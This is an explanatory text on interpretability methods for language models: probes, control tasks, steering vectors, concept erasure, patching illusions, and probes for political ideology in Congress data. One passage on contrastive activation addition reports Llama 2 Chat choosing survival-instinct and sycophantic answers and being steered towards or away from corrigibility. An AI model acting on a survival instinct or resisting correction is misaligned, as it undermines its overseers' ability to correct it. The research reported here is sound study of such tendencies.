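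AUC = Φ(d / (s × √2))

where d is the distance between the two averages along that direction, s is the standard deviation of the noise along it, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Along the mean difference, d and s are both 1, and the AUC is Φ(0.71) = 0.76.

To get the best linear direction, we multiply the mean difference by the inverse of the noise's covariance matrix. The result is proportional to (1, −0.9), so the probe takes the first number and subtracts 0.9 times the second. The two averages stay 1 apart, because the second number has the same average in both groups. The variance of the noise, however, drops to

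1 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9² = 0.19

This makes s about 0.44 and raises the AUC to Φ(1.62) = 0.95.

The second number contains no information about immigration, and on its own it would give an AUC of 0.5. The probe gives it a large weight because doing so cancels most of the noise in the first number. The weights therefore don't show where the model stores the topic, and the rise in AUC from 0.76 to 0.95 isn't evidence of a second concept.

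The probe's advantage also depends on the noise staying correlated in new texts. If it were uncorrelated, subtracting the second number would add noise instead of removing it. The probe's AUC would fall to 0.70, while the mean difference would still give 0.76.

Ridge regression can produce either direction, depending on the penalty λ. Without a penalty, it finds (1, −0.9). As λ grows, λI outweighs AᵀA, and the weights approach a multiple of the mean difference if the activations have been centred on zero. A moderate penalty might give (1, −0.45), with an AUC of 0.87. Two researchers who use different penalties on the same data can therefore report different "immigration directions".

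The fitted probe is clearly better for detecting immigration in similar texts. But adding it to steer the model also shifts the unrelated second number, as with the "cat" probe in the superposition example.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A quick check is to shuffle the labels, refit the probe and test it on held-out data. The AUC should be close to 0.5, and repeating the check shows how much it can vary by chance. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) ran the check ten times and averaged the results. But shuffling removes every pattern from the labels, so the check doesn't measure how easily a probe could memorise a pattern.

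In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes for parts of speech in ELMo, a language model from 2018, and also trained probes on a control task with meaningless labels. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it in every sentence, so "run" might always count as a preposition. The probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

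A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 1,000 hidden neurons, got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The nonlinear probe's high score on the real task is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, since the probe could have memorised the tags of most words. Hewitt and Liang raised its selectivity to 16.6 by cutting the hidden neurons to 10, with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random inputs during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

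Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but those on the second were more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify words more easily from the first layer, which would help them memorise.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to control for position. Its probes predict whether an activation from a chain of written-out reasoning leads the model to the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. As a control, the paper shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other relationship between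 activations and labels. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For immigration, we could shuffle the labels within each newspaper. A probe that only recognised newspapers would do about as well on the shuffled labels.

The ordinary control task, which uses purely random labels, does not catch this kind of problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation encodes the property. That inference seems too strong. If most of our immigration paragraphs came from one newspaper, a probe that detected the newspaper's house style instead of the topic would still be highly selective, because it would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones.

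Low selectivity is ambiguous too, because activations that preserve the identity of each word make a control task easier for any probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe alone. Its method got 74.48% on a control task for parts of speech, which would have made it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

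### Places, dates and new kinds of data

A random split between training and test data can make the test too easy. If several paragraphs report the same court ruling on asylum, and some end up in each set, the probe can recognise the ruling instead of the topic. The usual remedy is to keep related paragraphs in the same set, for example all those about one event or from one newspaper.

In their study of space and time, Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of 39,585 places around the world, such as "Caspian Sea", through the Llama-2 models of 2023 and fitted ridge probes to predict latitude and longitude. With a random split between training and test data, the probe for the largest model had an R² of 0.911, meaning that it explained 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places outside its training data. R² was lower for places in the United States (0.864), the years in which historical figures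 died (0.835), and places in New York City (0.359). A nonlinear probe with 256 neurons did slightly better for the world (0.926) and worse for New York (0.312), so a linear formula seems to capture nearly everything these probes can recover.

The spelling of the names explains part of the result. Garg's floor for the world data, based on sequences of two to four letters, has an R² of 0.61. The probe's R² of 0.911 covers 77% of the distance from that floor to the maximum of 1, which is still a strong result. For New York, the floor is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.37. The probe's R² of 0.359 is inside that interval, so it is not evidence of a map of the city.

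A probe trained to predict the locations of places around the world could construct a map that the model doesn't have. Suppose the model only has a separate direction for each country. A probe could multiply each direction by its country's latitude and add up the results, which would put both Lyon and Marseille near the latitude of central France. This would work quite well on a random split, because the training data would include other French places.

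Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left whole countries out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out a place's country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction relative to others but at the wrong position. Leaving out New York boroughs raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, not far from guessing. Gurnee and Tegmark consider the result for countries weak evidence that the model itself has learned spatial features, and they admit that directions for larger regions could still explain it.

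The same approach can separate stance from topic. *Topic Aware Probing* (2024) trains a probe on texts about one topic and tests it on that topic and on others. A large gap in performance means the probe relies on topic. A probe for political stance trained on texts about immigration, for example, should also work on texts about guns.

Transfer to an entirely different dataset is often even more convincing. Garg re-examined probes by Marks and Tegmark (2023) that predict whether a statement is true. On two datasets of statements that compare numbers, a classifier that uses only the text reaches 97% to 99% accuracy, so a high probe score there is weak evidence that the probe detects truth. But after training on those two datasets and testing on statements about Spanish–English translation, the text classifier scored 49%, which is chance, while the published probes scored 97%, a result that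 wording can hardly explain.

### Black or white, mine or yours

A low score can also mislead. A well-known example is OthelloGPT, a small transformer that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a board with 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) used probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes were more accurate than linear ones, which suggested that the model stored the board in a nonlinear form.

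Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels. Instead of "black" and "white", they used "mine" for discs of the player whose turn it is and "yours" for the opponent's. These are their accuracies at the first of the eight sites they probed and at the best one:

| Probe | First site | Best site |
|---|---|---|
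| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

A linear probe on an untrained network never got above 37%.

The label makes such a difference because a linear probe can add variables but cannot multiply them. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The colour of a disc is then m × t, where 1 is black and −1 is white. If all four combinations of m and t are equally common, the colour is uncorrelated with both, and the best linear fit gives both zero weight. A nonlinear probe can learn the product. Two linear probes, one for black's turns and one for white's, could also learn it, because t would be constant for each.

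This may also be why the linear black-or-white probe levels off at 75%. On average over a game, about half the squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square but guessed the colour of each disc would get about three-quarters of the squares right. The 75% is also below Garg's floor, a classifier that knows who placed each disc but ignores all flips, which gets 80% on black and white. A similar classifier for "mine" and "yours" gets 81%, well below the linear probe's 99%, so the activations must also reflect the flips.

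OthelloGPT is a toy model, but Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, and concluded in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that they also learn the layout of the board. Outside games too, when a linear probe fails, the model may lack the concept, store it nonlinearly, or have a linear representation of a closely related concept that nobody has thought to label.

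### What high accuracy does not show

A probe can pass all these tests even if the model does not use the information, because information that no later layer uses can remain in the residual stream. Passing them also does not show that the model has added information, because an activation cannot contain more information about a paragraph's topic than the paragraph itself does.

A probe may also find a direction that the model doesn't use. In the countries example, later layers might use the direction for France to predict French words, while nothing in the model depends on the probe's latitude direction. Gurnee and Tegmark note that their own probes might be combining simpler features that the model does use.

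Results from OthelloGPT give a reason for caution in interpreting probes. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which their probes read the whole board correctly and the earliest layer at which the model had the right set of legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the model often had the moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, so it cannot have derived them from that board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it takes a shortcut when few empty squares are left. They describe probing as correlational, and they separately changed the activations along the probe's directions to test whether the model uses the board at all.

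## Intervention experiments

Researchers test whether a model uses a direction found by a probe by changing an activation along that direction while keeping the text and weights fixed. If later layers use a sentiment direction, moving an activation along it should make the model call a film terrible instead of great. The change should have no effect if no later layer uses the direction, even if a probe can accurately predict sentiment from it.

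### Adding, removing and patching

Let h be an activation and v a unit vector along a concept's direction. Steering adds a multiple of v, and the researcher chooses the multiplier α:

h′ = h + αv

Projection removal subtracts the part of h that lies along v:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Activation patching needs a second run on a source text, such as the same review with the opposite sentiment. The researcher copies the source activation s into the run on the original text. Copying all of it gives h′ = s, and copying only the part along v gives

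h′ = h + [(s − h) · v]v

In the earlier example, h = (2, 1, 2) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), so the projection of h onto v is 2. Adding 3v to h gives (3.8, 3.4, 2) and raises the projection to 5. Removing the component along v instead gives (0.8, −0.6, 2) and lowers the projection to 0. If the source activation is (1, 3, 0), which has a projection of 3, patching h along v gives (2.6, 1.8, 2).

Steering and patching test whether changing the activation along the direction is enough to change the output, while removal tests whether the model needs the direction. Removal sets the projection to 0, which is not always neutral. If ordinary texts have projections around 5, removal pushes the activation to an extreme value, and setting the projection to its average would change the activation less. Patching avoids this problem because the new projection comes from a real text, but the combination of that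 projection with the rest of h might not arise from any text.

### The sentiment direction

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues used all of these operations in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), on small open models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families with 85 million to 2.8 billion weights. They generated short film reviews from a template with slots for an adjective and a verb, and had the model complete each review's conclusion with a word like "great" or "terrible".

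Five methods each produced a sentiment direction from the activations at the adjectives. They included the mean difference, the weights of a logistic regression, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as much as possible. In GPT-2's first layer, the mean difference and the regression weights had a cosine of 0.99. The least similar pair had a cosine of 0.73, and a random direction had at most 0.03 with any of the five.

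They then patched along each direction in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights. The first column below gives the average shift in log-odds on template reviews with new adjectives, where 100% is a complete switch to the source review's sentiment. The second gives the share of 460 pairs of real reviews in which patching flipped the prediction, using directions taken only from the template reviews.

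| Direction | Shift, template reviews | Flipped, real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 53.5% |
| Mean difference | 73.9% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 16.8% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.6% |

These figures are for the best layer, which slightly inflates every row. The random direction shows that patching alone doesn't cause the effect. But the simple directions flip only about one real review in six, so most of what the model uses to classify real reviews must lie elsewhere or take a different form. Tigges and colleagues suspect that the direction would split into several more specific ones.

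The removal test used real reviews that a larger Pythia model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the DAS sentiment direction at every token and layer lowered accuracy to 62% (guessing would give 50%). Removing random directions changed it by less than 1%. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half the total loss. A comma expresses no sentiment, so the model must have gathered information there from the preceding words and used it later.

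Steering the model by adding larger negative multiples of the direction made its continuations of an enthusiastic review gradually more negative, but they stayed fairly coherent.

### Contrastive activation addition

Contrastive activation addition is a widely used recipe for steering vectors. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, start from multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a behaviour and the other its opposite. One question tells the model that its developers want it to use more slang and asks whether it consents. Each question yields two prompts that are identical except for the answer letter at the end, A or B. The steering vector is

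v = average of (activation at the letter for the behaviour − activation at the letter for its opposite)

The topic and wording of a question are the same in both prompts, so they largely cancel. The answer letters differ within each pair, but this difference averages out across pairs if the behaviour is answer A about as often as answer B. An earlier method took the difference from a single pair of prompts, which gives a much noisier vector. When the model writes, the researcher adds the vector v times a multiplier at every position after the user's prompt.

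Panickssery and colleagues tested steering at every layer and found the largest effects at layer 13 of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 Chat and usually at layer 14 or 15 of the 13-billion-weight version. In the larger model, they used 50 new questions to measure the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour. For corrigibility (accepting changes from the developers), it was 0.45 with a multiplier of −1, 0.57 without steering and 0.83 with +1. For survival instinct, it was 0.28, 0.35 and 0.63. Prompting the model to give corrigible answers gave 0.79 without steering, and adding the vector raised this to 0.93.

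Sycophancy did not follow the pattern. It fell from 0.63 to 0.56 with a multiplier of −1, but it also fell to 0.60 with +1, so a positive multiplier does not always increase the behaviour. On open-ended questions, larger multipliers visibly worsened the text, so Panickssery and colleagues limited the range.

### Erasing a concept

Removing one direction often leaves the concept readable from other directions. *Null It Out* (2020) addresses this with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe, removes its direction from the activations, and repeats with a new probe on what is left until the probes do no better than guessing the most common label.

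The two-number example from the probing experiments shows why removing one probe's direction may not be enough. The average activation was (1, 0) for paragraphs about immigration and (0, 0) for the rest, and the strongly correlated noise made (1, −0.9) the best probe. If we remove that direction, a new probe on the remainder still has an AUC of 0.63, and a second round would remove the rest of the activation. If we instead remove the mean difference, (1, 0), only the second number is left, and the AUC is 0.5 after one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one removal based on the means in word vectors blocked linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the similarities between other words less.

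*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average activation. The "if" part holds because, with a convex loss such as the one for logistic regression, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss on that class's average activation. If all the averages are the same, the classifier can do no better than if it saw that one activation every time, in which case it could only make a constant guess.

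Many changes would equalise the averages. The LEACE method makes the one with the smallest average squared change to the activations:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, and W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P projects onto the directions that correlate with the label after this rescaling, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For a concept with two classes, the formula simplifies to

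h′ = h − [q · (h − μ) / (q · δ)] δ

where δ is the mean difference and q is δ multiplied by the inverse covariance matrix of the activations. The vector q has the direction of the best probe in our example, so LEACE measures the concept with the probe and subtracts it along the mean difference.

If the two groups of paragraphs are equally common, μ is (0.5, 0). For the activation (2, 1), subtracting μ and applying the probe (1, −0.9) gives 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6. LEACE subtracts this from the first number, which changes the activation to (1.4, 1). Setting the first number to its average would give (0.5, 1), a change of 1.5 instead of 0.6. Both methods equalise the group averages, but LEACE keeps the part of the first number that can be predicted from the second.

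The guarantee covers only linear classifiers and convex losses, so a nonlinear probe may still find the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can have an AUC other than 0.5 when its averages over positive and negative examples are equal. Suppose nine out of ten positive examples score 1, the tenth scores −9, and all negative examples score 0. Both averages are 0, but the AUC is 0.9.

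To measure how much language models rely on parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), *LEACE* erased this information from the activations at every layer. Erasing at one layer changes the activations in all later ones, so the method has to fit each layer's eraser on activations that the earlier erasers have already changed. LLaMA 7B's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. An older method, SAL, raised it to 3.24, so a study that used only SAL would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

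LEACE may overestimate it too. The loss of the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters rose from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 from predicting words by their overall frequency alone. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still predict common words, so the erasure probably damaged other things as well.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model needs the information that is easy to probe. They studied BERT, a 2018 model that predicts words from the text on both sides. For each of six grammatical properties, they trained a probe on the last layer, erased the property with INLP, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. In the main experiment, BERT's input includes the word it has to predict, so its accuracy is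 94% before anything is erased.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, property erased | Word prediction, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

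Probes detected the start and end of phrases with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, but erasing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Grammatical role had the lowest probe accuracy, yet erasing it reduced performance the most. Across the six properties, the correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure was only 0.085. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the phrase boundaries alone show that probes can easily detect information the model does not use, at least in the last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

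With the word hidden, erasing coarse part-of-speech information lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. This makes sense because grammar narrows down a conjunction such as "and" or "but" much more than it narrows down a noun.

The sizes of the drops are less trustworthy. To erase grammatical roles, INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Elazar and colleagues checked whether erasing a property also removed other information by giving BERT the correct labels for that property and retraining its final step. Accuracy recovered for most properties but reached only 74% for grammatical roles, so erasing them had removed other information too.

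Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties. With INLP, removing random directions lowered accuracy more than erasing the property did in two of the three cases. For fine parts of speech, accuracy was 14.6% after erasure and 4.9% after random removal, so this comparison is no evidence that BERT uses them. LEACE removed only 45 directions, compared with 765 for INLP, and accuracy was 71.0% after erasure and 94.0% after random removal. BERT therefore does seem to use fine parts of speech, but erasing them lowers accuracy by about 23 points rather than the 80 measured with INLP.

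### Good probes that steer badly

A direction with a high AUC can steer poorly. In the two-number example, a step of length 1 along the probe (1, −0.9) changes the first number by only 0.74 and also changes the unrelated second number by −0.67.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much this matters in three chat models with 8 to 12 billion weights. They varied a penalty like the λ in ridge regression to produce a series of directions ranging from the covariance-adjusted probe to the mean difference. A stronger push has more effect in any direction, so they compared directions at strengths that produced equal side effects, measured as the change in next-word probabilities on unrelated sentences.

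The best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean differences. But for steering towards true answers, the best probe was only 21% to 64% as effective as the mean difference. For steering sentiment, the probe and the mean difference were about equally effective, and some directions between them steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference. Most of this gain disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering.

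*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that probes and steering also work best at different layers in models that process images and sound as well as text. The remedy is to choose both the direction and the layer by their measured steering effect on separate data, and to always include the mean difference among the candidate directions.

### Pushes that would change any output

A large enough push in any direction will change what a model writes. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the open model OLMo towards or away from social events in stories. At the highest strength, steering in a random direction lowered the share of social events by 7.8 points compared with no steering. Steering in the probe's direction raised the share to 33.9 points above the random result, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 24.9 points below. General damage to the model is unlikely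 to produce opposite effects for opposite pushes, so testing both directions is a useful control.

The other control is a comparison with random directions, preferably several, since a single one may happen to be unusually harmless. The random directions should also have the same side effect as the tested direction. Sadeghi and Becker matched side effects when they steered their three models towards answering "I don't know". Among questions where a model's wrong answers varied from one attempt to the next, steering turned an additional 44%, 30% and 18% into abstentions, compared with 7%, 9% and 1% for a random direction. Most of the effect was therefore specific to the tested direction, although the random direction produced nearly a third as much in the second model.

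### Information that returns in later layers

A model may still use a concept even if erasing it does not change the output. A linear eraser leaves nonlinear traces, and later layers can turn these back into a direction. For instance, the neurons of the next layer could compute the colour of an Othello disc from whether it belongs to the player to move and which colour that player has, even though a linear probe cannot.

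Elazar and colleagues tested whether later layers of BERT recover a concept after it is erased. They erased coarse part-of-speech information at one layer and trained new probes on all the later ones. After erasure in any of the first seven layers, the accuracy of these probes was only 6 to 13 points below normal. After erasure in the remaining layers, it was 17 to 46 points below. An experiment that erases a concept at a single early layer and finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't depend on it. Probing the later layers after the erasure is a control for this. If the concept has come back, erasing it layer by layer is a stronger but more damaging test.

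### Patches that use an unusual pathway

Patching along one direction can change the output through a pathway the model does not normally use. Suppose the first number of an activation is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, but no later layer uses it. The second number is always 0, but later layers would make the output more positive if it rose. Patching from a positive review, (1, 0), into a negative one, (−1, 0), along v = (0.71, 0.71) gives (0, 1). The output becomes more positive, which makes v look like the model's sentiment direction, but only because the patch gave the second number a value it never has in normal runs.

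*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this illusion and argues that suitable dormant directions probably exist in any large activation space. Other researchers have disputed the paper's explanation of one such case. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) give a more general account in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. In the example, patching along the perpendicular direction (0.71, −0.71) would set the second number to −1 and cancel the effect of v.

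Methods that train a direction for maximum effect tend to find such parts. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite the 109.8% result for DAS in the sentiment study, where patching the whole activation gives 100%. They trained DAS directions on similar film reviews in the last layer of six small models. Patching along these directions moved the log-odds 2.0 to 4.8 times as far as replacing the entire input. Training the directions to match the effect of the whole activation, rather than maximise their own, removed most of the excess.

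The control is to patch the whole activation at the same place. If this does little, a large effect from one direction reflects how the direction was trained more than how the model normally works. In the sentiment study, the mean difference stayed below the whole activation at 73.9%, and it had not been trained to change the output. It is therefore better evidence that these models use a sentiment direction than the higher DAS figure is.

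## Studies of political ideology

Political ideology is convenient to probe for because political scientists had already scored American lawmakers from left to right. Several researchers have used these scores, or party labels, to find a political direction in language models and then steer the models along it. Their probes are accurate, but it is hard to tell what they detect, because ideology, party and choice of topic are so closely correlated in the US Congress that a probe trained on one can succeed by detecting another.

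### Lawmakers' names and voting records

*Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) takes its labels from DW-NOMINATE, a statistical model that places lawmakers close together if they vote alike. The model's first dimension runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The study used the scores of all 552 people associated with the 116th Congress (2019–2021), including replacements, non-voting delegates and the president.

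For each lawmaker, Kim and colleagues asked a chat model to generate a statement by that person and supplied the start of the answer, "In 2019, [name] said that". They recorded the output of every attention head at this point. Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each lawmaker yielded 1,024 vectors of 128 numbers. They fitted a separate ridge regression to each head's output, training on half of the lawmakers and testing on the other half, and then swapped the halves. They measured success by Spearman's rank correlation between the predicted and actual order of the lawmakers, which is 1 if the orders match and around 0 if they are unrelated.

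| Model | Best linear probe | Best nonlinear probe | 32 best heads averaged | Shuffled scores | News outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.854 | 0.855 | 0.870 | 0.152 | 0.798 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.846 | 0.838 | 0.864 | 0.140 | 0.764 |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.861 | 0.872 | 0.885 | 0.156 | 0.720 |

The most predictive attention heads were mainly in the middle layers. Nonlinear probes had no clear advantage over linear ones. They did slightly better in one model, slightly worse in another and about the same in the third.

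Shuffled scores probably give 0.15 instead of 0 because this is the best result out of 1,024 heads. With 276 lawmakers in each half, a chance correlation averaged over both halves typically differs from 0 by about 0.04, and the largest of 1,024 independent averages would be about 0.14. Picking the best head inflates the real results much less, since the tenth-best head in Llama 2 still reaches 0.837.

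The penalty λ also had little effect on accuracy. The best head in Llama 2 reached 0.82 without a penalty, 0.85 with λ = 1 and 0.84 with λ = 1,000. Accuracy is therefore little help in deciding which of the resulting directions the model uses.

### What party alone would predict

A rank correlation of 0.85 sounds like a precise measurement of ideology, but a probe could get most of the way there by knowing only each lawmaker's party. Suppose that the two parties are equally large and every Democrat has a lower score than every Republican. If we write ranks as fractions between 0 and 1, Democrats have an average rank of 0.25 and Republicans 0.75, and the variance of all ranks is 1/12. A probe that separates the parties but orders the members of each at random gets its covariance with the true ranks only from the party averages, which lie 0.25 on either side of the middle. The rank correlation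 is therefore

0.25² / (1/12) = 0.75

If the probe instead gives all members of a party the same score, their predicted ranks are tied. The variance of the predicted ranks falls to 0.25², and the correlation becomes

0.25² / √(1/12 × 0.25²) = 0.87

A formula that gave every Democrat one score and every Republican another would therefore match the best results in the table, even though it could not distinguish Elizabeth Warren from Joe Manchin, who was also a Democrat at the time.

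Ridge regression almost never produces exact ties, so 0.75 is the fairer comparison. If a probe separates the parties perfectly and has a rank correlation of r within each party, its overall correlation is 0.75 + 0.25r. Under that assumption, r would be about 0.4 for the best single heads and about 0.5 for the averages of 32 heads. If the probes put some lawmakers in the wrong party, r would have to be higher to produce the same overall correlations.

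Kim and colleagues do not report correlations within each party, so these figures are only an inference. They suggest that the heads carry some information about which members of a party are more conservative, but much less than one would expect from the headline number. This information might not be about ideology. If a model predicts party more confidently for outspoken, well-known members, and these members also tend to have extreme scores, ranking members by that confidence would put them in roughly the right order.

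One of the paper's robustness checks has the same problem. Kim and colleagues cubed the DW-NOMINATE scores, which keeps their order but changes their spacing, and fitted new probes. The rank correlation barely changed, but the share of variance explained (R²) in Llama 2 fell from 0.82 to 0.61. A probe that detected only party could show a similar drop. If Republican scores were spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 and Democratic scores from −0.8 to −0.2, party alone would explain 89% of the variance in the scores and 58% of the variance in their cubes. The drop therefore may not mean that the heads follow the original scale in particular.

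### From politicians to news outlets and essays

The models may also have memorised the scores, which are freely available online. To test this, Kim and colleagues applied the probes, without retraining them, to prompts that asked for a statement from each of 400 popular US news outlets. The predictions had correlations of between 0.72 and 0.80 with ratings by Ad Fontes Media, whose panels include a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning analyst.

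This is the strongest result in the paper. News outlets have no voting records or party membership, so the probes must detect something else that Fox News shares with Republican politicians. It is less clear whether the probes measure degrees of slant, because a probe that only sorted the outlets into a left half and a right half would again get 0.75.

Kim and colleagues also ran the probes on each token of essays that the models wrote about political issues. In Mistral's essay on immigration, one probe gave liberal scores to the arguments of people who support immigration and conservative scores to those of its opponents. Since the topic stayed the same, the probe was responding to something closer to stance than to topic. But the essay described other people's views, so the scores do not show what the model itself would recommend. Kim and colleagues selected these examples and leave a systematic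 test to future work.

The zero point of such a probe is not reliable outside its training data. On 90 unsteered essays per model, the average score was slightly to the right of zero for all three models (0.05 for Llama 2 and Vicuna, 0.14 for Mistral). Yet GPT-4o rated the three models' unsteered statements on the same nine issues as leaning liberal. The essays and statements came from different prompts, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other. But anyone who wants to use a score of zero to certify a text as neutral would first have to calibrate the probe on texts of that kind.

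### Steering along the voting direction

Kim and colleagues tested whether the models use these directions by adding each head's probe weights to its output at every token. They scaled the weights by how much the head's activations normally vary and by a strength between −30 and 30. They intervened on the 16 to 96 most predictive heads and had the models write 1,134 short essays on nine issues. GPT-4o rated each essay on a 7-point scale from liberal to conservative. On a sample of 21 essays, its ratings agreed closely with the average ratings of ten Americans, some from each party and some from neither.

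With 64 or more heads, the correlation between steering strength and rated slant was 0.61 for Llama 2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion and worst on free speech and trust in science. When the prompt listed the basic facts, steering also worked on two topics more recent than Llama 2's training data, a strike by American car workers and a law on nuclear energy. The correlations were 0.47 and 0.48, though with only 21 texts for each.

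The effect of steering depended heavily on which layers the heads were in. Steering heads in the first 21 layers of Llama 2 gave a correlation of 0.54, whereas steering those in the last 11 gave −0.02. Some late heads still predict ideology very well, including one in layer 26 with a correlation of 0.84, even though changing the political information in these layers no longer affects what the model writes.

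Stronger steering made the text less coherent. GPT-4o judged fewer than 40% of each model's answers coherent when the steering strength went beyond 30 in either direction. At −50, Mistral kept repeating "or are not able to work" in a statement about abortion. Kim and colleagues therefore kept to the range from −30 to 30, but steering within that range could still produce contradictions. At a strength of 20, Llama 2 wrote that people should be able to marry someone of their choice "regardless of their gender", and in the next sentence that marriage is between a man and a woman. The researchers ran no capability benchmark, so their results do not show whether weaker steering also harms the models' knowledge or reasoning.

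### Tweets from Congress

Tam (2026) argues in *The Amplifying Mirror* that a lawmaker's vote score gives no information about how partisans talk. She instead used 190,491 tweets by sitting members of Congress from 2016 to 2023, each labeled with its author's party. When she asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to guess the party from a single tweet, it was right 64.4% of the time. She then fitted a logistic regression at each layer to the residual stream at the end of each tweet.

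The cross-validated AUC was 0.53 to 0.70 in layers 0 to 4 and 0.67 to 0.89 in layers 5 to 13. It passed 0.92 at layer 14 and reached 0.945 in the last layer. For steering, Tam chose layer 18, where the direction is already stable but a change can still affect later layers. The cross-validated AUC at that layer was 0.935. Projecting the tweets onto the learned weights gave 0.945, but this figure seems to include tweets from the training data.

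Tam attributes the poor results in the earliest layers to those layers capturing little beyond surface cues in the words. But the probe reads only the last position of the tweet, where the activation mostly reflects the last token until the first layers have moved information there. The low AUC at layer 0 therefore shows only that one cannot guess the party from a tweet's final token. Testing whether one can guess it from all the tweet's words would require a word-count baseline, which Tam does not report.

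The difference in means between Republican and Democratic tweets gives a much lower AUC at layer 18, 0.715. Tam takes this gap as evidence that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions, but the gap could arise even if only one dimension carries the concept, because a probe can do far better than the mean difference by cancelling noise, as in the correlated-noise example. Tweets differ in ways unrelated to party, such as length, tone and occasion, and some of this variation will lie along the mean difference. Partisanship may well have several dimensions, but a better test would be to train one probe on tweets about health care and another on tweets about immigration, and see how well each works on the other topic.

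### What else the tweets give away

Tam validated the probes with five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. She does not mention keeping each author's tweets in the same fold. If the split was random, almost every author had tweets in both the training and test sets, since even a thousand authors would average about 190 tweets each. The probe could then learn to recognize a particular Republican by a slogan, a home state or a way of signing off.

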